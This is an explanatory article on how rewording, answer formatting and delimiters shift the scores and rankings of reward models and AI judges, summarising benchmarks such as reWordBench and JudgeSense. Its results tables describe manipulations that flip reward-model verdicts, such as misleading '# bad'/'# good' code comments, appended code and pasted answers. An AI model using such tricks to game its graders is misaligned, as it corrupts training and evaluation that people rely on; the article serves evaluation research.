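# How wording, answer style and delimiters change the rankings that reward models and AI judges produce, and how to audit it

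## How verifiers turn text into scores and rankings

A verifier is a system that scores, compares or accepts the outputs of an AI model. Developers rely on verifiers because training runs and benchmark tests produce far more answers than people could grade by hand. Each call to a verifier returns a verdict, which can be a score, a label, or a choice between answers. Leaderboards use these verdicts to rank whole models. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to one prompt, ranks them by score, and keeps the top one. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as the reward used to train a model.

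Every verifier works on text, and the same content can take many forms. A question can use different synonyms, an answer can be a paragraph or a list, and a final result can appear in a box or under a heading. Switching between these forms sometimes changes the verdict. Whether it also changes the ranking depends on the kind of verifier and some simple arithmetic.

### The kinds of verifier

A reward model gives a prompt and an answer a numerical score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. Developers start with a language model, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks). They add a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number. They then train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where someone has marked one answer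 as better, until the better answer tends to score higher. Because the model receives content and formatting in the same token sequence, a stray newline or heading mark can influence the score just as a word can.

Two types of reward model return more than one score per answer. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the probability that the answer will turn out correct, and its user then averages these estimates, multiplies them or takes the lowest. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so the text has to show where each step ends. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a setup in which a special marker follows each step and the model produces a score at each marker, using only the problem and the steps so far. Many systems split the text at newlines or other fixed delimiters, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025).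 If a system splits at newlines, an extra line break can create an extra step with its own score.

A judge is a language model that follows written instructions. The best-known judge prompt comes from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, and Lambert prints it in full. It tells the model to act impartially, to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to favour an answer for its position or length. The user's question comes next, followed by the two answers, each with a marker line at its start and end. The judge must write a short explanation and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. Other judges grade one answer at a time on a numerical scale, or reply yes or no.

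A language model judge computes a probability for every possible next token, and the standard scoring method keeps only the most probable score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that this method produced ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. They instead averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. If a judge gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to 8, the standard method returns 7 and the weighted average is 7.4. If a change of wording shifts those probabilities to 45% and 55%, the standard score rises to 8, while the average rises only to 7.55. The same shift in probabilities can therefore change the score a lot, a little or not at all, depending on how the score is calculated.

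An answer checker decides whether an answer matches a known reference. *AutoVerifier* (2026) defines its inputs as a question, a reference answer and a candidate response. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes how a rule-based checker extracts a piece of the response, normalises it, and compares it with the reference. The form of the response can cause problems at any of these steps. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a checker that matches strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, although they are equal. Xin gives cases where a checker accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it.

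Checkers can also be language models. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used exact string matching for one set of questions, a mathematics library for another, and a small Llama model for several more. The Llama model saw the reference answer and replied YES or NO. It is a checker because it has the reference answer, but it is also a judge, so the categories overlap.

### Four places where form can vary

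A geometry problem from the benchmark in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows where the changes enter. The benchmark consists of altered items from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The task is to find angle B in a triangle ABC inscribed in a circle, where AB is a diameter and angle A is 14°. The better answer recognizes that the right angle must be at C and gives 76° in a box. The worse answer puts the right angle at B and gives 90 under the heading "# Answer".

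The alternatives below are illustrations, and 76° is the correct answer in every version.

| Where the form varies | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many degrees are in angle B? | What is the size of angle B in degrees? |
| Judge instruction | Decide which answer solves the problem correctly. | Which of the two solutions is the correct one? |
| Answer | The reasoning as a paragraph | The same reasoning as a numbered list |
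| Separators and reply format | The result in a box; the judge replies "A" or "B" | The result under a heading; the judge replies "1" or "2" |

A judge is exposed in all four places. A standard reward model receives no judge instruction, so it is not exposed there. A rule-based checker that only compares a final result with a reference is unaffected by the wording of the question, but it depends heavily on the separators to find the result.

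The second row is the easiest to overlook because the instruction stays the same from item to item and seems like a fixed part of the setup. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is a benchmark that pairs different wordings of the same instruction. In one pair, the two wordings are "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Both call for a YES or NO answer, and the statement being judged is identical, byte for byte.

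### When a change of form reverses an order

Most reward models take the meaning of their scores from a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength p, and the probability that item 1 wins against item 2 is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Scores can be negative, so the usual version writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eˢ. Dividing top and bottom by the first strength then gives

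P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

This probability is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. In training, developers minimise the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer that people chose.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score of 2.1 has no meaning alone. A ranking depends on the margin, m = s₁ − s₂. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) shows that the signs of the margins between all pairs determine the whole order, and that two items change places exactly when the margin between them crosses zero.

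Now let a change of form move the first score by d₁ and the second by d₂. The new margin is

m′ = (s₁ + d₁) − (s₂ + d₂) = m + (d₁ − d₂)

If both answers' scores shift by the same amount, the margin between them doesn't change. The order reverses only when the shifts favor the lower-scoring answer by more than the original margin. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* (2026) applies this condition outside language models, using it to diagnose ranking reversals between methods in biology.

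Suppose two answers score 2.1 and 1.8. The margin is 0.3, and the formula puts the probability that the first is better at about 0.57. Rewording the question then shifts the scores by −0.5 and −0.1, to 1.6 and 1.7. The first score has fallen by 0.4 more than the second, which exceeds the original margin, so the second answer now leads by 0.1, with a probability of about 0.52 of being better. If both scores had fallen by 0.5, the first answer would still lead by 0.3. If they had fallen by 0.5 and 0.3, it would lead by 0.1.

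A large change in raw scores is weak evidence that a ranking will change, and even a small change can alter the order. The number of flips in a test depends on how unevenly the scores move and how many pairs had nearly equal scores to begin with. Margins from different reward models are also hard to compare. Cheng's first proposition is that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order, but such a transformation can stretch or shrink the margins arbitrarily, so a margin of 0.3 may be wide for one model and negligible for another.

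A judge that sees both answers at once does not score them separately, so its margin is calculated slightly differently. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities that such models gave to the tokens "A" and "B". The logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities can serve as the margin, and a change of form affects it directly. Checkers offer less protection against a change made to both answers, because they accept or reject each one separately and there is no shared shift in score to cancel out. For example, if adding a full stop to both results makes a checker reject the correct one, and it was already rejecting the wrong one, a clear win becomes a tie.

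Even for reward models, the cancellation holds only among answers to the same prompt. One of Lambert's examples has five prompts with four answers each, and the five highest scores overall are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. None belongs to the fifth prompt, whose best answer scores 0.6. Suppose rewording that prompt raised all four of its scores by 0.15. Best-of-N would still pick the same answer for that prompt, but with a score of 0.75 that answer would enter the overall top five and replace one of the answers at 0.7.

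Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took scores from six reward models for a pool of answers to 378 prompts and kept the top 30% of the pool. They then subtracted each prompt's baseline from the scores of its answers, which cannot change the order of answers to the same prompt, and selected again. Between 23% and 50% of the selected answers changed, and the average helpfulness of the selection, which people had rated from 0 to 4, fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. A shift common to all answers to a prompt therefore matters when a reward model is used to filter training data across prompts, but not when it is used to choose among answers to one prompt.

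### Two notions of a harmless change

We can call a flipped verdict a fault only if we are sure the verdict should have stayed the same, and there are two grounds for being sure.

A meaning-preserving change alters a text without changing its content. For example, "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" and "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" are the same request. According to Wu and colleagues, an ideal reward model would give an answer nearly the same score with either wording.

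A ranking-preserving change may alter the scores of two answers but should not alter their order. For example, Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks before and after the prompt and each answer. This leaves the content intact but makes the answers look worse, so a verifier can reasonably lower their scores. It has no good reason to change which answer it prefers, because both have the same flaw.

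The quotation marks have to go around both answers. If they went around only one, the answers would differ in style, and a flip in a close contest might be reasonable. Even the same edit can harm one answer more than the other. Ten quotation marks, for example, probably spoil a two-word answer more than a page of argument. The claim that an edit preserves the ranking is therefore a judgement, and it is safest when one answer is clearly better on substance. In the triangle problem, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so punctuation should not change their ranking.

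### Stability and accuracy

A verifier is stable if harmless changes don't alter its verdicts, and accurate if its verdicts are correct. A stable verifier can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer will never flip when someone rewords its instruction. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure stability as the share of items on which a judge returns the same verdict under two wordings, and they state that a judge wrong on every item in the same way would get the perfect score of 1.0. Ordinary programs can also make entirely repeatable errors. One checker in Xin's audit allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so whenever it returned a verdict on an answer that was off by one from a reference of 10,000 or more, it accepted the answer.

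A judge's average accuracy can stay the same even when many of its verdicts change. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right under each of two instructions. If its 20 errors fall on different questions each time, 40 of the 100 verdicts have changed. An aggregate comparison with human ratings would miss this.

When a yes-or-no question has a single correct answer and two equivalent wordings produce opposite verdicts, one of the verdicts must be wrong. The average error rate over the two wordings is therefore at least half the flip rate, the share of questions on which the verdicts differ, so 40 flips in 100 questions imply an average of at least 20 errors. An auditor can calculate this minimum without knowing any of the correct answers. To attribute the flips to the wording, the auditor also needs to compare the flip rate with the repeat baseline, the rate at which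 verdicts change when exactly the same input is sent again. A flip rate of zero is compatible with any error rate, which is why Wu and colleagues also reported accuracy when they trained a reward model to be more robust.

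## Rewording the question and the answers shown to a reward model

Before a reward model scores an answer, software joins the question and the answer into one text using a chat template, the model's fixed layout for conversations, which puts a marker before each part. Some templates also add text that is in neither the question nor the answer. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) note in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that the templates of two leading reward models insert a default system message at the top.

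The reward model computes the score from its state at the last token, which depends on all the tokens before it. Nothing in this design separates a question's meaning from its wording, so rewording the question can change the two answers' scores by different amounts. Rewording one answer can change only that answer's score.

### The design of reWordBench

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by altering RewardBench items in 28 ways. Nine "controlled" changes use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Ten "naturalistic" changes imitate the noise of real use, such as paraphrases and typos. The other nine are domain-specific, with five altering code or mathematics answers and four concerning requests that a model should refuse.

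The paper uses ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard as of 2 December 2024. Seven score each answer and have between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The other three have 8 or 70 billion, read both answers in one prompt and pick A or B, so they are also judges. The published version adds an eleventh model, GPT-4o.

Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. Ranking accuracy is the share of items on which a model ranks the better answer above the worse one. Wu and colleagues compared this accuracy before and after each change, using only the items to which the change applies.

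One item asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, one more than the question asked for. The punctuation test puts spaces around every punctuation mark, so the better answer becomes "Dolphin and shark ." and the worse one gets a space before each comma. A reader would barely notice, but the model may receive different tokens, because many systems encode a full stop differently when it follows a space. Accuracy fell for all ten models, by 0.6 to 2.3 points.

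For the paraphrase test, the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rewrote the prompt and both answers, under instructions to keep the meaning exactly the same. The better answer became "Shark and dolphin." The worse one now began "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures". It's still obvious which answer is better, but the worse one has grown from 8 words to 14 while the better one still has 3, so the paraphrase changed the answers' relative length as well as their vocabulary. Accuracy fell by 7.9 to 15.6 percentage points, with the largest drop in the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, from 90.5% to 75.0%.

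### How far accuracy fell

The table gives the simple average of the ten models' changes in accuracy, in percentage points, and the range across models.

| Group | Change | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | −0.1 | −2.1 to +3.6 |
| Controlled | Spaces around punctuation | −1.3 | −2.3 to −0.6 |
| Controlled | A random Twitter handle or link at the end (two tests) | +0.5 | −2.2 to +9.1 |
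| Controlled | Five empty phrases such as "and true is true" | −1.6 | −7.0 to +12.9 |
| Controlled | Better answer pasted above the question, with a request to ignore it | −17.2 | −42.8 to −2.7 |
| Controlled | The same, pasted below the question | −11.2 | −29.1 to +1.5 |
| Controlled | Question in a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places | −22.3 | −64.3 to −4.7 |
| Controlled | Question in a cipher that shifts letters by 2 places | −26.3 | −72.6 to −7.4 |
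| Naturalistic | Paraphrase | −12.1 | −15.6 to −7.9 |
| Naturalistic | Translation into Spanish and back, five times | −14.0 | −20.7 to −5.2 |
| Naturalistic | Conversion to speech and back | −11.9 | −19.2 to −3.1 |
| Naturalistic | Look-alike letters from other alphabets | −30.4 | −39.0 to −19.8 |
| Naturalistic | Typos (five tests) | −5.2 | −19.0 to +6.0 |
| Naturalistic | One word deleted | −1.9 | −4.4 to +0.7 |
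| Code | Shortened variable names and spacing | −4.7 | −17.7 to +3.0 |
| Code | The comment "# bad" on every line of both answers | −1.9 | −19.5 to +22.0 |
| Code | "# bad" on the better answer, "# good" on the worse | −59.2 | −86.0 to −34.8 |
| Code | Each answer followed by the other answer's code | −48.5 | −78.0 to −17.1 |

Accuracy fell by an average of about 9 points across the controlled tests, 10 across the naturalistic tests, and 25 across the code and mathematics tests. The effect varied widely between tests, especially in the controlled group, where five of the nine tests changed average accuracy by less than 2 points and the other four lowered it by 11 to 26.

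Random guessing would score 50%. Excluding the four tests on requests that should be refused, accuracy fell below 50% in 18 of 240 combinations of model and change, and 15 of those 18 came from the last two rows of the table. When the better code had the comment "# bad" and the worse code had "# good", eight of the ten models fell below 50%, and the lowest scored 10.4%. When both had "# bad", the average drop was under 2 points, so the models were reacting mainly to the contrast between the labels. That contrast is hard to call a harmless change because, although the comments don't affect what a program does, a user has some reason to prefer code that isn't labelled bad.

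In the last row, the added code comes after a return statement and never runs, so each program behaves as before. A model unaffected by the order of the two snippets would get near 50%. Two models got 12.8% and 14.6%, which suggests that they gave the higher score to whichever answer ended with the good code.

Some accuracies rose, including that of QRM-Llama3.1-8B, which went from 70.6% to 83.5% when Wu and colleagues appended the empty phrases and from 69.5% to 91.5% when they added "# bad" to both answers. Nonsense can't have made the answers easier to judge, so the low starting accuracies are suspicious. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model also started low, at 79.2%, whereas Ghazaryan and Dönmez calculated 94.0% for it from RewardBench's public results. The two calculations average the items differently, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because they give similar figures for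 the smaller Skywork model, 91.2% and 92.8%. The way QRM and the larger Skywork model were run may have lowered their scores. Without these two models, the average drop under paraphrase is still 12.1 points.

The scoring model that was most accurate on the original items no longer led after 18 of the 28 transformations. The top four models had started within about one point of each other, so small changes in accuracy could reorder them.

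### Which changes keep the meaning

Wu and colleagues say the changes preserve either the meaning or the ranking, and conclude that leading reward models degrade substantially "even with minor input transformations". The results support this better for some changes than for others.

The changes that most clearly preserve meaning or ranking had small average effects, at most about 5 points. Adding quotation marks, spaces, links or empty phrases leaves the original words in place and affects both answers alike, and shortening variable names doesn't change what a program does.

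The two tests with a pasted answer also count as controlled, but they are more doubtful cases. The user quotes a text and asks the model to ignore it, and the answer then repeats that text word for word, so a strict reader might mark the answer down.

The ciphers preserve the meaning only for a model that can decode them. A model that can't decode them can't tell which answer fits the question, so a drop on these tests may reflect poor decoding. The prompt for the 2-place cipher, as printed in the paper's appendix, also gives the wrong shift, 13 places. Look-alike letters raise a similar problem, because a person sees normal text but the model receives unfamiliar characters. GPT-4o lost only 9 points on the look-alike test, compared with an average of 30 for the other ten models.

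Translation, speech conversion and typos preserve meaning only roughly, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. For translation, speech conversion and word deletion, they required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new texts, as measured by a separate language model, and they inspected the results by hand. But in their own example, the translated request reads "It names two animal species that live in the ocean", which is no longer a request. The better answer stayed intact in translation, while the worse one became "Common incidences of sharks, whales and dolphins from the ocean." Such damage can change which answer is better, or by how much.

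The evidence that ordinary rewording changes rankings therefore comes mostly from the paraphrase test, which depends on the paraphrases keeping the original meaning. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how often paraphrases fail to do so. GPT-4.1 rewrote 400 answers, two for each of 200 prompts. The researchers checked 40 by hand and found 39 valid, and a second model flagged 9 of the 400 as possibly invalid. At the second model's rate, at most 4.5% of pairs would contain a faulty answer, too few to explain an average drop of 12 points. However, Wu and colleagues used a different model to paraphrase and report only small-scale manual checks. RewardBench also has a category in which the answers differ subtly, and a loose paraphrase could easily erase those differences. Bad paraphrases may account for a few points of the drop, but probably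 not for most of it.

### Rankings and raw scores

Wu and colleagues measured rankings because most edits, including the quotation marks, change the quality of an answer at least slightly. New errors and new corrections partly cancel out in ranking accuracy, so the drops and rises in the table show only the minimum share of verdicts that flipped. For example, when the empty phrases raised one model's accuracy by 12.9 points, at least 12.9% of its verdicts had changed.

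The raw scores changed a lot, sometimes when accuracy barely did. Wu and colleagues warn that this could destabilise reinforcement learning, which uses the scores directly. In one mathematics test, they swapped the markers around the final answers, and the scores of correct answers fell while those of wrong answers rose.

The size of these score changes is hard to interpret. To compare models, Wu and colleagues converted scores to a scale from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, which compresses high and low values. An increase from 0 to 1 in the original score becomes an increase from 0.50 to 0.73, while an increase from 5 to 6 becomes one from 0.993 to 0.998. A model can therefore look steady on this scale because its original scores are far from zero. Even so, the changes were large enough that they trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, which reduced its drops in accuracy.

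### A template that did not fit the task

Wording can also distort a test when researchers turn an existing dataset into conversations. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did this to study social bias in 27 models, five of them in detail. One of their sources, ETHICS, contains pairs of everyday scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. In their first template, the user always asks "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and the scenario appears as the assistant's reply. The five models ranked the more pleasant scenario higher in 41.7% to 58.5% of 4,807 pairs, about as often as guessing would.

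They then changed the user's turn to a request for a first-person description of a pleasant situation. With the same scenarios as replies, accuracy rose to between 69.3% and 78.7%. A similar change to a set of short texts about acceptable and unacceptable actions had a larger effect.

| Model | Pleasant situations: first template | Second template | Acceptable actions: first template | Second template |
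|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49.7% | 69.8% | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 58.5% | 73.1% | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 41.7% | 69.3% | 39.4% | 99.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 54.4% | 76.8% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 50.6% | 78.7% | 67.5% | 97.4% |

A badly posed first template explains these results better than fragility does. A story about a pleasant day doesn't answer a yes-or-no question, and when neither reply answers the question, there is no clear reason to prefer the more pleasant one. The two templates also ask for different things, so switching between them changes the meaning. Ghazaryan and Dönmez likewise attribute the low scores to the evaluation format. The second template didn't raise scores on long Reddit posts about moral questions, where the models stayed near chance with both templates.

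The results on StereoSet, a test of stereotypes, are harder to dismiss. Each item gives a sentence about a person and several possible continuations. The first template showed only the sentence, and the second added "Continue the following text with one more sentence." With this instruction, the share of pairs in which InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant continuation above a stereotypical one fell from 56% to 13%. The share in which it scored an anti-stereotypical continuation above a stereotypical one fell from 59% to 45%, while for ArmoRM-8B that share rose from 46% to 51%. All three changes crossed 50%, which reversed the sign of the log-odds that the study reports.

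On StereoSet, the added instruction changed 13% to 23% of the individual choices between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations. Rescoring the same inputs in batches of a different size changed only 0.2% to 4.3%, so numerical noise can't explain the effect. Noise may explain more of the effect on WinoGender, which compares sentences that differ in a pronoun. An added instruction changed 9% to 32% of choices there, but rescoring alone changed 2% to 20%.

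Even on StereoSet, the first template left the task unclear, since a bare sentence in a chat may call for a reply instead of a continuation. The study doesn't properly test fragility, because that would require comparing several clear templates that ask for the same thing, and it has only one per dataset. It does show that a template can change the conclusions drawn about a model. With the bare sentences, InternLM2-7B seemed to give up relevance to avoid stereotypes, unlike the other four models, but it resembled them when the template included the instruction.

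### Newer reward models

The main reWordBench results are for models that led the field in December 2024. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reran the benchmark on reward models they had trained themselves and reported better robustness for their own method. The underlying items, which come from RewardBench, are also dated. Models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). If the scores of competing answers are also closer together on harder items, rewording those items would probably change more rankings.

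Tests of the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 models measure different things. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports statistically significant risks for the Qwen3-8B version under seven of ten changes to prompts or answers, on one set of safety items. The same model averages 70% accuracy on *RMGAP* (2026), which gives three equivalent prompts for each style of answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers under three paraphrases and measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts, which doesn't show how many rankings changed.

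*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), by contrast, found that reward models' preferences persisted after a language model rewrote every answer with different vocabulary and syntax. It reworded only the answers, whereas Wu and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts. The paired answers in *Personalized RewardBench* also differ in whether they meet a particular user's needs, which may produce score margins too wide for a paraphrase to reverse.

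## Changing the instructions given to a language-model judge

A judge usually receives the same instruction with every item, so the wording of that instruction can influence every verdict in an evaluation. Developers can reword the request without changing the task, or they can ask for a different kind of reply, such as a label alone instead of an explanation followed by a label.

### Two wordings of one request

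The most careful test of wording is JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues rebuilt after withdrawing a faulty first version. Its 880 items come from datasets that people had already labelled and cover four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is correct (factuality), rates a summary from 1 to 5 (coherence), picks the passage that better fits a query (relevance), or picks the better of two answers (preference).

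Each task has five versions of its instruction, and each item comes with two of them. One coherence instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)." Another begins "How coherent is the following text? Score it 1-5". Few human graders would notice which version they had received, because both define the ends of the scale in the same way, ask only for a number, and are followed by the same summary.

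The study used 25 judges. All but one ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable token each time. This should remove chance from the verdict, but the same prompt can still produce different replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore sent each of the two wordings twice, for a total of four calls per item. They calculated how often a judge's verdicts agreed across the two wordings and subtracted how often they agreed between repeated calls with the same wording. A negative result means that rewording changed more verdicts than resending did.

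For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence score under both wordings for 79.2% of the summaries. When given an identical prompt again, it repeated its score 99.8% of the time. Rewording the prompt therefore changed about 21 more scores in every 100 than rerunning it did.

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Average difference | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | −0.332 to −0.062 |
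| Factuality | 250 | Yes or no | −0.057 | −0.140 to −0.012 |
| Preference | 130 | A or B | −0.045 | −0.131 to 0.000 |
| Relevance | 250 | A or B | −0.034 | −0.114 to +0.008 |

Rewording therefore changed about 18 extra coherence scores per 100, but only 3 to 6 extra verdicts per 100 on the tasks with two possible answers.

The 25 judges in these averages are not fully independent. They come from eight vendors, and seven are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so a weakness in one will probably appear in the others. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by vendor to account for this, the standard errors of the averages grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. All four averages still differed from zero.

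That standard is easy to meet, however, because if two wordings give a judge even slightly different probabilities of each reply, the expected difference is below zero and a large enough study will detect it. It is more useful to ask whether the effect is big enough to matter. Bellibatlu and colleagues set that threshold at 0.02, or two verdicts in 100, although they chose it after seeing the first judge's results. With the judges grouped by vendor, only coherence and factuality clearly exceeded the threshold, while preference fell just short and relevance fell well short.

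All of this assumes that the paired instructions ask for the same thing, but no independent reader checked this. The assumption looks safest for coherence, where all five instructions use the same scale and endpoints. It is a little weaker for preference, where one instruction asks which response is "better" and another asks which is "stronger". The largest effect therefore comes from the task with some of the closest paraphrases.

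The loss varied widely between judges. On coherence, Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.332 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062. Model size predicted the loss poorly within Qwen3, the only family in which the study could compare sizes. On relevance, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 0.004, while the 8-billion and 32-billion versions lost 0.032 and 0.036. The study included no OpenAI models.

### Why ratings change most

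A small shift in a judge's probabilities is more likely to change a rating on a five-point scale than an answer to a yes-or-no question, because the scale has four boundaries between neighbouring scores and the question has only one.

To measure how much the width of the scale mattered, Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence scores into high (4 and 5) and low (1 to 3). The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the width explains about 59% of the effect, though a different dividing line would give a different share. The remaining loss is about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most of the changed scores had moved by a single point, so the changes matter less to someone who averages many ratings than to someone who acts on each one.

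Few of the judges were good at the coherence task. The best one matched the rounded average of the human ratings on 45.2% of the summaries, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it on 34.8%. Only 6 of the 25 judges reached 40%.

Judges may also be less stable on the narrower tasks than the results suggest. If rewording lowers a judge's probability of answering yes from 95% to 60%, the judge still answers yes at temperature zero, and the study records no change. The low figure for relevance could mean that judges are stable when they compare two passages, or that recording only a choice between A and B hides changes in their probabilities.

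### When chance hides the effect of wording

Six of the judges changed between 22% and 37% of their coherence scores when they were given the same prompt again. This noise shrinks the measure, so it is hard to interpret for these judges.

Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of answering yes under one wording and a 60% chance under another. Its verdicts agree across the two wordings 58% of the time. When it receives the same wording twice, they agree 82% of the time for the first wording and 52% for the second, which averages 67%. The difference between agreement across wordings and this average is −0.09. If a judge with no randomness switched from yes to no on 30% of the items, its rate of yes answers would also fall by 30 points, but the difference would be −0.30.

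Bellibatlu and colleagues left out any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, which removed 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. This slightly favours their main finding, because the average coherence loss is 0.158 with every judge included. The other averages change by 0.005 or less.

They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent the same items in batches of 50 and didn't let them set the temperature. Its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its measured loss from rewording fell from 0.206 to 0.124. The judge's verdicts had become less repeatable, although the lower loss alone would make it look more robust. Developers who plan to run a judge in a harness should test it there.

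### Do judges reduce sensitivity to wording?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies came from rigid scoring, and that scoring with language-model judges removes most of it. They tested seven language models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompts for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method scored a model by the probabilities it gave to the answer options and ignored what it would have written. Those scores can be wrong when a prompt leads the model to phrase its answer differently.

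On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the conventional method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash instead compared each written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between prompts for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two prompts put the models in the same order.

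The improvement was smaller on other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. On MATH, there was little room to improve because a program that simplified expressions before comparing them already reached 0.96, which shows that a well-built rule-based checker can be as steady as a language model.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that Hua and colleagues compared ways of scoring a model, while JudgeSense tests the judge that does the scoring. Hua and colleagues varied the prompts given to the tested models but kept the judge's instruction the same for each benchmark. Their results show that a judge can recognise a correct answer in many forms, but not how rewording the judge's own instruction affects its judgments.

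The two findings are compatible, partly because the judges did different tasks. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the judge saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. The judges in JudgeSense had no reference answer, and rating the coherence of a summary is much less clear-cut. A judge with a reference answer may well be less sensitive to the wording of its instruction, but neither study tests this directly. The closest evidence is that replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the ARC-Challenge results.

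The objection about rigid scoring could also apply to JudgeSense, which counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. A judge that wrote a sentence instead of a letter could look unstable when it had only ignored the requested format. This can't explain the coherence result, because every judge gave unreadable replies to fewer than 1% of the coherence prompts. It could matter more for relevance, where several judges gave unreadable replies to more than 5% of the prompts.

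Hua and colleagues also present evidence that stable averages can hide changes on individual questions. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The tested model was right under some prompts and wrong under others on 27% of the questions overall and on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Because human markers had replaced the rigid scoring, this part of the sensitivity comes from the models.

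### Two smaller tests of judge prompts

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question went against the majority. The order of the answers varied at random, so this figure includes some effect of position as well as chance.

For ten of the questions, Yagubyan wrote a second judge prompt and ran each prompt 20 times with each model. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of question and model. Chance could account for some of them, because a majority can easily tip when a judge is almost evenly split. In the main experiment, a random sample of 20 verdicts had the same majority as the full 50 about 97% of the time. At that rate, two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt would disagree in roughly 1 combination out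 of 20. Five is noticeably more, but 20 combinations is a tiny sample. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed the judge's procedure as well as the wording.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Who Judges the Judge?*, which presents a system that predicts which judges will be reliable on each item and combines the scores of the best ones. To test its robustness, they removed the list of valid scores from the judges' prompt. An average of about 30% of the scores moved by one point. This is close to the JudgeSense result, where the median judge gave 24% of the summaries different coherence scores under two wordings.

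Li and colleagues consider their system robust because agreement with people changed much less. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores from the two prompts either both matched the human score exactly or both missed it on 439 of 495 items. On average, 3.5 of the 4 judges the system chose also stayed the same after the change.

Not all of the 439 items have stable scores, however. If a person gave a summary 5 and the judge's score moved from 3 to 4, neither score matches the person's, so the item counts as unchanged. On the remaining 56 items, or 11.3%, whether the judge agreed with the person depended on the prompt. Li and colleagues report no rerun of the same prompt, so chance may explain part of this figure and part of the 30%. Their result is reassuring for someone who wants to know how well a judge agrees with people overall, but less so for someone who relies on individual scores.

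### Changing the criteria and the reply

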